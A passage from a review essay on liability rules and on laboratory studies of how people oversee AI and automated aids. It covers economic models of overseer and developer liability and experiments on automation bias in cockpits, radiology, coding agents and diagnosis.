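An overseer can also know that a system is imperfect and still fail to pay attention. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) considers systems that act alone until they meet a situation they cannot handle, such as partly self-driving cars. A more autonomous system needs the overseer less often, but the overseer is less attentive when it does. The paper distinguishes "sophisticated" overseers, who know they will be less attentive, from "naive" ones, who do not.

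The paper includes a numerical example in which each intervention costs the overseer 40, on top of any harm that results from inattention:

| Autonomy | Chance the overseer must intervene | Harm per intervention | Expected harm | Development cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 12 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 6 | 25 | 39 |

The highly autonomous system has the lowest total cost. But expected harm first rises from 10 without AI to 12 with the less autonomous system, because the overseer still has to intervene often and does so less attentively than someone working without AI.

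The example assumes that a quarter of overseers are naive and value only the interventions they avoid, which are worth 16 with low autonomy and 32 with high autonomy. To sell to everyone, the developer can charge no more than these overseers will pay. If overseers bear all the harm, the developer earns 11 from the less autonomous system and 7 from the more autonomous one, so it builds the less autonomous one. If the developer bears the harm, it earns −1 from the less autonomous system and 1 from the more autonomous one, so it builds the more autonomous one, which is the better system. But it can then earn 2 by raising the price to 42, which only sophisticated overseers will pay, leaving naive overseers without the system.

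In this version, attention depends only on how autonomous the system is, so liability cannot improve it. Obidzinski and Oytana also consider overseers who can pay closer attention by making an effort. Attention then rises with the overseer's share of liability and falls with autonomy, and the same increase in liability produces less extra attention when the system is more autonomous. Full overseer liability is again optimal in this second version, but only because every overseer in it is sophisticated. Obidzinski and Oytana leave out people who do not know that their attention lapses, because such people have no reason to work at it. Liability is also least likely to improve these people's attention.

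### An overseer who can pay to check

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an overseer who can check an AI's recommendation for or against a risky activity. The overseer might be a lawyer deciding whether to take a case to trial or a doctor considering surgery. Sometimes the AI hallucinates, and its recommendation is then no better than a coin toss. The overseer can check the recommendation at a cost, which exposes some hallucinations and never mistakes a sound recommendation for one. If the activity goes wrong, somebody must compensate the victim, and the overseer suffers a reputational loss whoever pays.

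A liable overseer checks only if the AI is moderately reliable. If it hallucinates too often, the overseer ignores it and chooses the safe activity, and if it rarely hallucinates, checking costs more than it saves. In one illustration, with units taken here as thousands of dollars, the risky activity is worth $4,000 to the overseer and has a 30% chance of doing $20,000 of harm. If harm occurs, the overseer also suffers a reputational loss of $4,000. A check costs $200 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. The model's formulas imply that a liable overseer checks favourable recommendations if the AI hallucinates between about 11% and 86% of the time. If the developer is liable instead, the overseer never checks, because a 30% chance of losing $4,000 does not deter them from an activity worth $4,000.

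A larger reputational loss can make overseers check the system even when the developer is liable. They may also check too much. Because they don't have to pay damages, they may use a system so unreliable that a liable overseer would ignore it, and then check it to protect their reputation.

The argument for making the developer liable is that overseers know how good the technology is in general but cannot see how much the developer has invested in improving it further. Overseers won't pay for an improvement they cannot see, so a developer with no liability does not invest in one. A liable developer invests in order to pay less in damages. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material generated by its AI. The promise gives Microsoft a reason to invest in avoiding infringement,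 but it also gives customers less reason to check for it themselves.

Making the overseer liable therefore means giving up the developer's investment. De Chiara and colleagues prove that this can be worthwhile only if it leads the overseer to check, and even then it may not be. In their illustration, overseer liability is better if the basic technology hallucinates in between about 35% and 86% of cases. Below 35%, developer liability is better, even though a liable overseer would still check at rates down to 11%.

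"Better" here means a higher total value for everyone, which can come with more harm. Suppose the basic technology hallucinates in 30% of cases. If the overseer is liable and checks, harm occurs in about 0.9% of cases. If the developer is liable, it cuts the hallucination rate to about 20%, but nobody checks, and harm occurs in about 2.9% of cases. Developer liability still produces slightly more total value, because checks cost money and an overseer who finds a hallucination abandons the activity, which would have been harmless 70% of the time. Someone who cared mainly about preventing harm would prefer overseer liability.

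Better technology can also lead overseers to stop checking too soon. Suppose the developer is liable and overseers check only to protect their reputations. Once the technology improves past a certain point, they stop. Because they ignore the damages the developer pays, they may stop while checking is still worthwhile overall. The developer then has to spend more on accuracy to limit the claims against it, and the combined profits of developer and overseer can fall. Better checking tools can have a similar drawback, because a developer that expects overseers to catch more errors may invest too little in avoiding them.

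### Liability that depends on checking

De Chiara and colleagues also examine conditional liability, under which the developer pays if the overseer checked the AI's recommendation and the overseer pays if they did not. This gives overseers a strong reason to check, so they check more than they would under either of the other rules, and more than is worthwhile.

The benefit of checking depends on what a court can establish afterwards. If the court can tell that a check took place but not what the overseer found, and reputation matters little, the overseer will check only to pass liability to the developer. The overseer will then follow a favourable recommendation even after finding a hallucination. In the illustration, an overseer would check for this reason whenever the AI hallucinates in more than about 5% of cases. These checks would look diligent in the records but would not prevent any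 harm.

If the court can also see the result of a check, an overseer who finds a hallucination can no longer pass the liability to the developer, and so has a reason to act on the finding. Some waste remains in low-risk activities. The overseer would pursue these anyway once the AI recommended them, but may still pay for a check in the hope that it finds nothing, because the developer would then be liable. A check that often misses hallucinations serves this purpose better than a thorough one.

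Conditional liability also weakens the developer's incentive once its system becomes very good. The developer pays only if overseers check, so when the system is reliable enough that nobody checks, the developer has no liability and no reason to invest further. De Chiara and colleagues find that at that stage, making the developer liable whether or not anyone checks is better.

### Fault rules in hospitals and on roads

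Other economists have found that fault-based rules can work well. *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) models an AI developer and a doctor who can each take care to prevent harm to a patient. It finds that holding the developer strictly liable and the doctor liable only for fault is efficient. This combination resembles strict liability with a contributory negligence defence.

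Chopard and Musy present this result as support for the European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, which they describe as combining the same two rules. The EU withdrew the proposal in February 2025. Chopard and Musy also find that it is efficient for the doctor alone to bear full liability, which agrees with Obidzinski and Oytana's result for an unbiased overseer. An earlier version of the paper, Chopard and Musy (2024), emphasises that which rules are efficient depends on how the doctor and the developer divide the compensation when both must pay, and on whether their care is complementary, meaning that more care by one makes the other's care more valuable, or whether one's care can substitute for the other's.

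*Automatorts* (Talley, 2019), a preliminary paper, applies the standard accident model to autonomous vehicles. The human in the model is a pedestrian, cyclist or other driver whom the vehicle might hit, not someone supervising the vehicle. The developer chooses the range of situations that the software can handle. The vehicle avoids every accident within that range, and only the human's care can help prevent one outside it.

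Pure strict liability again removes the human's reason to take care, and the developer spends too much on widening the software's range to compensate. A negligence rule that sets a standard for the software's range can lead both sides to take the right amount of care, as can strict liability with a contributory negligence defence.

Talley finds that these rules may need damages larger than the harm. Widening the software's range would both prevent accidents and spare people the effort of taking care, but ordinary damages cover only the accidents. If each encounter outside the range costs a pedestrian $2 worth of care, and one such encounter in a thousand still ends in an accident, damages would have to rise by $2,000 per accident to make the developer take account of that care.

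Talley does not analyze human monitors, such as the person in the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and leaves them for later work. Part of the analysis may still apply to them. Pedestrians need to take care only in situations that the software can't handle. If they can recognize those situations, they should save their care for them. Otherwise, they have to take the same moderate care every time, which is too much in some situations and too little in others. An overseer who can't tell when an AI system is likely to fail has the same problem.

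### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether the overseer can see how accurate the AI is. Full overseer liability works in Obidzinski and Oytana's model because an unbiased overseer knows the AI's accuracy and will pay for more of it. De Chiara and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they make accuracy visible in their model. The developer needs liability as a reason to invest only when its investment is hidden. A hospital that tests a system on thousands of its own scans is closer to the case where accuracy is visible, while a small law firm that subscribes to a chatbot is closer to the case where the developer's investment is hidden.

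In *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) model how an AI developer responds when liability falls entirely on healthcare providers. They study a US rule that makes providers liable for relying on algorithms that are less accurate for some groups of patients. Doctors in the model know how accurate the AI is for each group, and the developer earns a fee each time they use it. As liability rises, doctors at first use the AI less for the disadvantaged group. At higher levels of liability, the developer improves the AI for these patients, and doctors' use of it for them recovers. An experiment that required everyone to use the AI would miss the possibility that doctors respond to liability by avoiding it.

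The models also differ on whether a court can tell how careful people were, as fault rules require. Talley assumes it can, while Obidzinski and Oytana assume it can't, because the effort is mental, and so they don't consider a fault standard for the overseer. Conditional liability works tolerably if the court can see what a check found, but badly if it can see only that a check took place. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) centers on this question and shows that the best rule can range from no liability to strict liability, depending on what the records reveal. Developers design some of those records, and may do so with future lawsuits in mind.

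Biased beliefs about the AI's accuracy weaken the case for full overseer liability, even if accuracy is visible in principle. De Chiara and colleagues assume that overseers form correct expectations about accuracy, even though they can't observe it directly. An overseer who underestimates the error rate will check too little under any rule that relies on expected damages. A fault standard with a sufficient penalty might work better, because people can do a required check without believing the AI is likely to be wrong.

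Finally, most of these results assume that whoever is liable can pay. Hay and Spier showed in 2005 that full consumer liability is optimal for products that harm third parties if consumers have enough money and can see how safe the product is. If consumers can't pay the full damages, making the manufacturer cover the shortfall may be better. A small AI developer may also be unable to pay. De Chiara and colleagues note that the best allocation of liability would then change, and that regulation before any harm occurs might be necessary.

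### What experiments can test

None of these models contains data on how people behave. Laboratory experiments can test the models' assumptions about how overseers respond, but they cannot settle whether courts can obtain useful records or whether developers can pay, because the answers depend on the particular legal system and company.

The simplest test of these models would independently vary the AI's error rate and the share of the loss that participants bear. Participants should check more when they bear more of the loss and less when the AI is more accurate, and their share of the loss should matter less when the AI rarely makes mistakes. If the share made no difference at any error rate, that would count against all the models that derive effort from expected damages.

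Experimenters could also ask participants how often they think the AI errs, then tell them the true error rate. This should make people check more if they were checking too little because they overrated the AI, but it should make little difference if their attention lapses even though they already know the rate. To separate the effect of reputation from that of money, an experimenter could reveal some participants' mistakes to their colleagues without fining anyone.

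Testing conditional liability would need a slightly different design. Participants could pay for a check that releases them from liability, and the experimenter would record whether they bought it and whether they acted on the result. If the experimenter counted only the checks, the rule would look successful even if people ignored the results.

It would be much harder to test the idea that developer liability makes overseers more careful by making the AI less accurate. One participant could play the developer and choose the accuracy of a system that another participant oversees. But a choice made by a volunteer for a few dollars would be weak evidence of what a company with competitors and a reputation to protect would do.

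## Laboratory studies of people monitoring automation

In the economic models, an overseer checks less as a system becomes more accurate, and more as their own share of the loss grows. Long before economists modelled AI developers, psychologists were studying the effect of accuracy, mostly with volunteers at simulated cockpit displays. In the early experiments, every participant had the same duties and the same stake in the result (usually none), so differences in vigilance between groups came from the automation and not from who was responsible for errors.

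### Constant and variable reliability

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known of these experiments in 1993. Participants did three things at once on a computer: they kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed an aircraft's fuel and watched its engine gauges for malfunctions. An automated routine dealt with most of the malfunctions, and participants had to step in when it failed. For some participants, the routine handled a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 or 9 of every 16. For the rest, the share switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

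People whose system kept changing caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose system was constant caught about 33%. Participants caught over 70% when they monitored the gauges without automation while still doing the other two tasks, so the gauges were not especially hard to read. In a second experiment, people had only the automated gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures. The low catch rate therefore depended on competing work as well as on the automation.

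The failures were not always rare, since the less reliable routine left seven malfunctions to the participant every ten minutes. A plausible explanation is that people form a settled view of a system that behaves consistently and turn their attention elsewhere, but have a reason to keep watching one whose behavior keeps changing.

### An aid that missed some events

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, tested whether an automated aid makes people miss things they would otherwise have seen. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They followed a target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the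 aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (a 59% catch rate), while students without it missed 0.18 (97%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although checking the map or gauges would have shown that they were wrong.

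The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the 12 where it was wrong. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do in a real cockpit, which counts of correct responses don't measure.

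Unlike the biased overseers in Obidzinski and Oytana's model, the students underrated the aid, so too much faith in it does not explain their errors. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed on average that it had announced 81%. Their estimate of how often its directives were right was about as pessimistic. They still missed two-fifths of the events it failed to announce.

Skitka also asked the students afterwards whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. The 39 who answered varied, and those who agreed more strongly made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 with missed events and 0.66 with wrong directives followed, on a scale where zero means no relationship and one a perfect one. Students who thought the aid had given more bad directives made fewer errors of both kinds. (One sentence in the report reverses this second finding, but the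 signs in its table are clear.)

This is early evidence that vigilance is correlated with psychological responsibility, but weak evidence that feeling responsible makes people vigilant. Skitka did not try to make some students feel more responsible than others. The students also answered the questionnaire after the flights, and a student who had spent an hour following the aid might well say it had taken over the job. Belief that the aid improved accuracy correlated with errors almost as strongly, at 0.44 and 0.59, so the responsibility questions may partly have measured general reliance on the aid.

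### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experts make the same mistakes as students, who have no professional habits to protect them. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

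Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

The radiologists never rated the images unaided, so some of that gap reflects the benefit of correct suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. These differences could push the result either way. Radiologists with real patients might take more care, but they would also have less reason to doubt a system that rarely errs.

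Sánchez describes a smaller experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. These cancers correspond to the events that Skitka's aid did not signal. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. People may therefore be responding to advice in general rather than to anything specific to machines.

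### Programmers and a coding agent

A coding agent produces finished work, whereas a cockpit aid flags problems and a screening tool rates images. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who each supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it contained a silent defect, one that passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. In the rest, it visibly failed those checks, and a comment explained why. The experimenters told participants beforehand that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

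Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond running the compulsory checks, such as trying an example or asking the agent to look again. Often these efforts could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code to total a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

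In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five they looked at the evidence and did not see what it meant. In 23 tasks, their checks were too general to target any particular risk. More vigilance of the same kind would have helped little. Skill seems to have mattered more. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with coding agents made no detectable difference.

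Participants who missed defects mostly did not know they were at risk of doing so. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed a defect. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed another, these ratings averaged almost a point higher for the task where they caught the defect.

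Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at what happened after a visible failure. When the next task contained a silent defect, participants resolved 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they resolved only one of 11. A single correct task may therefore have been enough to remove the suspicion that the failure had created. But only six people had the longer sequence, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%. Participants also resolved about four in ten silent defects overall, whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the round. The 50% rate right after a failure was therefore only modestly higher than usual, and the contrast depends mainly on the low rate in the longer sequence. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

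### How often a sensible person would look

All these experimenters counted missed errors without setting a norm for how much checking was warranted. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* reproduces, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argued that researchers must first work out how often an ideal monitor would look at each display. Someone watching several displays will miss some signals even if they divide their attention perfectly.

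One standard for ideal monitoring comes from communications engineering. An observer must sample a changing signal at least twice in each cycle of its fastest movement to avoid losing information. If a gauge needle can swing up and back in ten seconds, the observer must check it every five seconds, and can check a slower needle less often. The rule leaves out the time and attention each check takes and what the check might prevent, so it is more an upper limit on how often to check than a target.

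A simple calculation brings in the costs. Suppose faults that the automation misses appear f times an hour, stay visible for d hours, and cost L each if nobody sees them. Each look costs c, mostly in neglect of other work. A look finds a fault with a probability of roughly fd, so looking is worthwhile if:

fdL > c

If that condition holds, the best plan is to look once every d hours. Looking more often finds nothing extra, and looking less often misses problems that are worth the effort of catching. If the condition does not hold, the best plan is never to look. The system's reliability determines f, and therefore whether looking is worthwhile, but it doesn't affect how often to look when it is.

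*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* similarly concludes that, in a flight simulation with one automated task, the optimal strategy does not depend on the automation's reliability. Its model, applied to data from an earlier experiment, indicates that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention inefficiently. But they became more efficient as the sessions went on, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

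The same reasoning makes some of Skitka's results seem more sensible. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone, so a student had to look about every ten seconds, or 400 times over the eight flights, to catch every gauge event. Students without the aid had 78 gauge events to find, about one for every five looks. The aid left only four gauge events unannounced, so a student who had it would have had to look 100 times for each event it missed, while also steering.

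Following the wrong directives is harder to excuse. The aid gave 94 directives, six of them wrong, so a student who checked every one would have found an error about once in 16 checks. Students knew exactly when and where to look, and they believed that nearly one in five directives was wrong, yet they followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. They also did not noticeably use the attention they saved, since they steered no better than students without the aid.

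Still, these students had nothing to lose. By the formula, somebody who bears none of the loss should never look, and they did much better than that. One of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked a high-stakes task more. The same researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some described deliberately skipping checks on unimportant work, while others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. Low checking can therefore be deliberate or unintended. The programmers' high confidence suggests that many of them were not knowingly trading accuracy for time, since a person who had made that trade should have been less sure that the code was right.

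### Practice, training and feedback

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

Later evidence gives some support to the second conclusion. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model advice with errors deliberately inserted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The course did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. An older study, the second in the NASA report, suggests that some instruction does help. Students who were told beforehand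 about both kinds of automation error followed fewer wrong directives than other students, though they missed as many unannounced events.

Feedback on a person's own misses may work better than general warnings. Dissanayake and colleagues divided their tasks into two rounds and showed participants their results after the first. Participants then caught 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made additional checks on about 92% of tasks in both rounds, so the improvement came from recognising defects more often and perhaps from choosing better tests, although the evidence for better tests was weaker. Because everyone received feedback, practice may account for part of the gain. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect "a trap in the questions". That suspicion is reasonable in a laboratory but may fade over months of ordinary work.

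### What payment changes

If people check little because checking isn't worth their while, paying them for accuracy should change their behaviour. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, set out the reasoning in a model. A person can accept an AI's answer, which is right with probability P_AI, or work out their own, which is right with probability P_H. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. The person does best to accept the AI's answer if:

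P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns $10, a wrong one costs $10, and a person values the effort of working out the answer at $1. The effort is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points, so someone who could be right 90% of the time will rationally accept the answer of an AI that is right 86% of the time. With $100 at stake on each side, the threshold falls to 0.5 percentage points, and the same person will work out the answer. People can therefore over-rely on AI without any lapse of attention or mistaken belief, and larger stakes should reduce this over-reliance.

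Experiments partly support this. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that participants relied less on wrong AI answers when they could earn a larger bonus for doing the task properly. Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses for working independently on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify 30 blurred images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had worked out the answer themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had worked out the answer themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

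The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The flat bonus led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 50%, accepting the AI's answer earns an average of 2.7 pence and working alone earns 3, before counting effort, so the scheme pays people to ignore better advice. This is somewhat like De Chiara and colleagues' conditional liability, under which an overseer may pay for a check only because it changes who bears the loss.

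Payment has much less effect when people are wrong about the AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films. The researchers chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer, and in three of the experiments some of them gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The following figures are for participants who had AI advice.

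| Experiment | Money at stake | Requests for advice, out of six | Answered "I don't know" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 5.44 | 1% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 4.93 | 2% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 5.27 | 2% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 4.53 | 8% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | Advice appeared automatically | 1% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | Advice appeared automatically | 7% | 14% |

Money made people ask for advice less often and get more answers right, but it did little to restore their willingness to admit ignorance. With money at stake but no AI, participants said they didn't know between 21% and 41% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of money on this willingness, but they found no sign of that. Money had a small effect and the AI had a large one, whether or not the other was present. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments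 by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied an AI's accuracy and found that incentives did not stop people from following it when it was wrong.

Under these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Among people who had both the advice and money at stake, fewer than one in five answers were right, so they lost more than six cents per answer on average. They would have lost nothing by declining every question, but they didn't know that the advice was bad. In Study 2, participants with money at stake rated their confidence at about 74 when they had AI advice and 38 when they did not, and it is reasonable to answer when that confident. Their mistake was in what they believed about the AI, and a larger payment would have given them no new information about it.

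Participants in these experiments were paid for correct or independent answers to short questions. None were paid to watch for rare failures over several hours, the kind of task in which attention is most likely to lapse, and none had to justify their answers to another person. The results are therefore better evidence of when people choose to rely on an AI than of whether a stake in the outcome can keep them alert.

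## Experiments that change who answers for the result

A bonus for correct answers gives people a stake in the result but doesn't make them answerable for it. A small group of experiments tests the effect of responsibility more directly. Researchers give all participants the same automated help but tell some, chosen at random, that they are responsible for the result or will have to justify it. If those participants check more than the others, the message is the likely cause.

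### Physicians who carried or shared responsibility

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) varied how responsibility was divided between physicians and an AI system's developers. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform and randomly assigned them to four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult, with advice from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Liu and Wu excluded nine physicians who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group.

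The physicians first read a statement about who was responsible. In one group the physician carried full responsibility, and in another the physician and the developers shared it equally. A third group had what the paper calls dynamic responsibility, in which reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group was not told who was responsible.

For each case, physicians gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning. If the two diagnoses matched, the system moved on to the next case. If they differed, physicians saw a prompt worded for their group, then could revise their diagnosis and rate their confidence again.

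| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Calibration score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full physician responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal sharing | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Responsibility cues at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The groups did not differ noticeably in their first diagnoses, so the differences arose after the physicians saw the AI's advice. Physicians who saw the cues made about 1.25 more correct diagnoses out of ten than the control group. If the cues had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand (P = 0.004). The equal-sharing group made about one fewer correct diagnosis out of ten than the control group, but Liu and Wu call this evidence only suggestive (P = 0.07).

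Telling physicians they were fully responsible barely changed their average score, but this is weak evidence that doing so has no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.9 percentage points to a gain of 9.8. With 24 people per group and scores this varied, an experiment is likely to detect only differences of about 13 points or more. The control physicians may also have assumed they were fully responsible, as physicians usually are, in which case the other group learned nothing new from the statement.

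The comparison between full and equal responsibility comes closer to the economic models, because equal responsibility halves the overseer's share. As the models predict, physicians with full responsibility did better, by ten percentage points. But the P value was 0.047, and this was one of six comparisons between pairs of groups, so the result could easily be due to chance.

Liu and Wu define calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, as the absolute difference in each case between confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and correctness, which is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The reported scores look too low for that definition. The group with the cues got 28% of its diagnoses wrong. To average 0.040, these physicians would have had to rate their wrong diagnoses below 2 on the original seven-point confidence scale, even if they gave every right one a 7. Few physicians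 would submit a diagnosis they thought was almost certainly wrong.

The scores make more sense if they measure the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. In that case, and if the gap reflects overconfidence, the equal-sharing group was about 88% confident and 50% accurate, while the group with the cues was about 76% confident and 72% accurate. A difference in calibration as large as the one between the equal-sharing and control groups would rarely arise by chance (P < 0.001). But a physician who feels 75% sure of every diagnosis and gets three in four right can score well on this measure without knowing which diagnoses are wrong.

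### Did the cues increase vigilance?

Liu and Wu suggest that the cues led physicians to check more rigorously, but they did not measure checking directly, for instance by timing how long physicians spent rereading a case. They did record revisions, which were more common under both equal sharing and the disagreement cues than in the other two groups. Of the two groups that revised more, one became more accurate, while the other did not and may have become less accurate. A physician may revise a diagnosis after rethinking the case or may defer to the AI, so the number of revisions is a poor measure of vigilance. Both groups also reported a lighter mental load, which would be surprising if the cues had made physicians work harder.

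The accuracy figures also don't measure how often physicians caught the AI's errors, because they combine cases where GPT-5.2 was right with cases where it was wrong. A physician who accepted good advice more often would score higher without catching any errors.

The cues may also have worked for a reason unrelated to responsibility. They combined a message about who was responsible with a prompt at the moment of disagreement, and a neutral prompt to look at the case again might have helped just as much. Adding a group that sees only the neutral prompt would test this.

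Either kind of prompt can appear only if the overseer and the AI disagree. When a physician and GPT-5.2 made the same mistake, the system went straight to the next case, so the method could not help with errors that both made at the start. It also relied on physicians committing to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, whereas many overseers see the AI's answer first.

The responsibility was also hypothetical, since no patient could come to harm and nobody could sue. Liu and Wu recorded their planned analyses before collecting data, but they entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias low but still advised readers to be careful with claims about the main outcomes.

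### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Older experiments changed only whether people had to account for their work, not how responsibility was divided. The best known is *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. They used the flight simulation from Skitka's NASA report, in which participants steer and watch gauges with the help of a fallible aid. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Other kinds of accountability did not have this effect. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still cites the result in discussing what reduces automation bias.

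A likely explanation is that people put their effort into whatever they expect to be asked about. A participant who must answer for accuracy has a reason to check the aid's directive against the gauge, while one who had to answer only for steering would have a reason to keep watching the target. A code reviewer whose manager counts the changes reviewed each day is accountable for that number, but has no extra reason to look for faults.

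Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported earlier that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance showed less automation bias. Seeing oneself as accountable is different from being told so, and the difference mattered when the same researchers studied professional pilots.

In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits in simulated flights that gave them opportunities to make omission and commission errors. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues and less likely to make errors.

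That second finding is a correlation, because the researchers did not decide which pilots would feel accountable. A conscientious pilot may feel accountable and check the instruments without either causing the other. Checking may also lead to the feeling, since a pilot who has just double-checked everything has good reason to report feeling accountable for dealing with the automation. The researchers also made this comparison after the planned one had found nothing, so the result needs a fresh test more than a planned finding would. The pilots' accounts of their flights were not fully reliable either, as some "remembered" expected cues that had never appeared.

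Assigned accountability worked with participants in the other experiment but not with pilots. Professional pilots may already expect to answer for a flight, so an experimenter's announcement would add little. The experiment may also have failed to detect a real effect on the pilots.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task in which an aid helped them identify targets. They varied both the students' accountability and the aid's reliability, which was 60% for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. That fits the economic models, in which a less accurate system gives people more reason to check only if they have something to lose. However, there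 were only about 13 students for each combination of accountability and reliability, so the result needs to be replicated.

In all these experiments, the participants might have been responding to the researcher in the room as much as to the prospect of explaining themselves. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tried to remove the researcher's influence. Forty people played a computer game with an automated agent while no authority figure was present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data.

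The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared, their own scores and the agent's scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions or how heavy they found the workload. So the expected interview may have changed behaviour without changing the feeling that Wilkins was trying to measure. But the groups also differed in whether they believed anyone was recording them, and the game measured cooperation with an agent rather than detection of its errors.

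### A legal duty and a warning about errors

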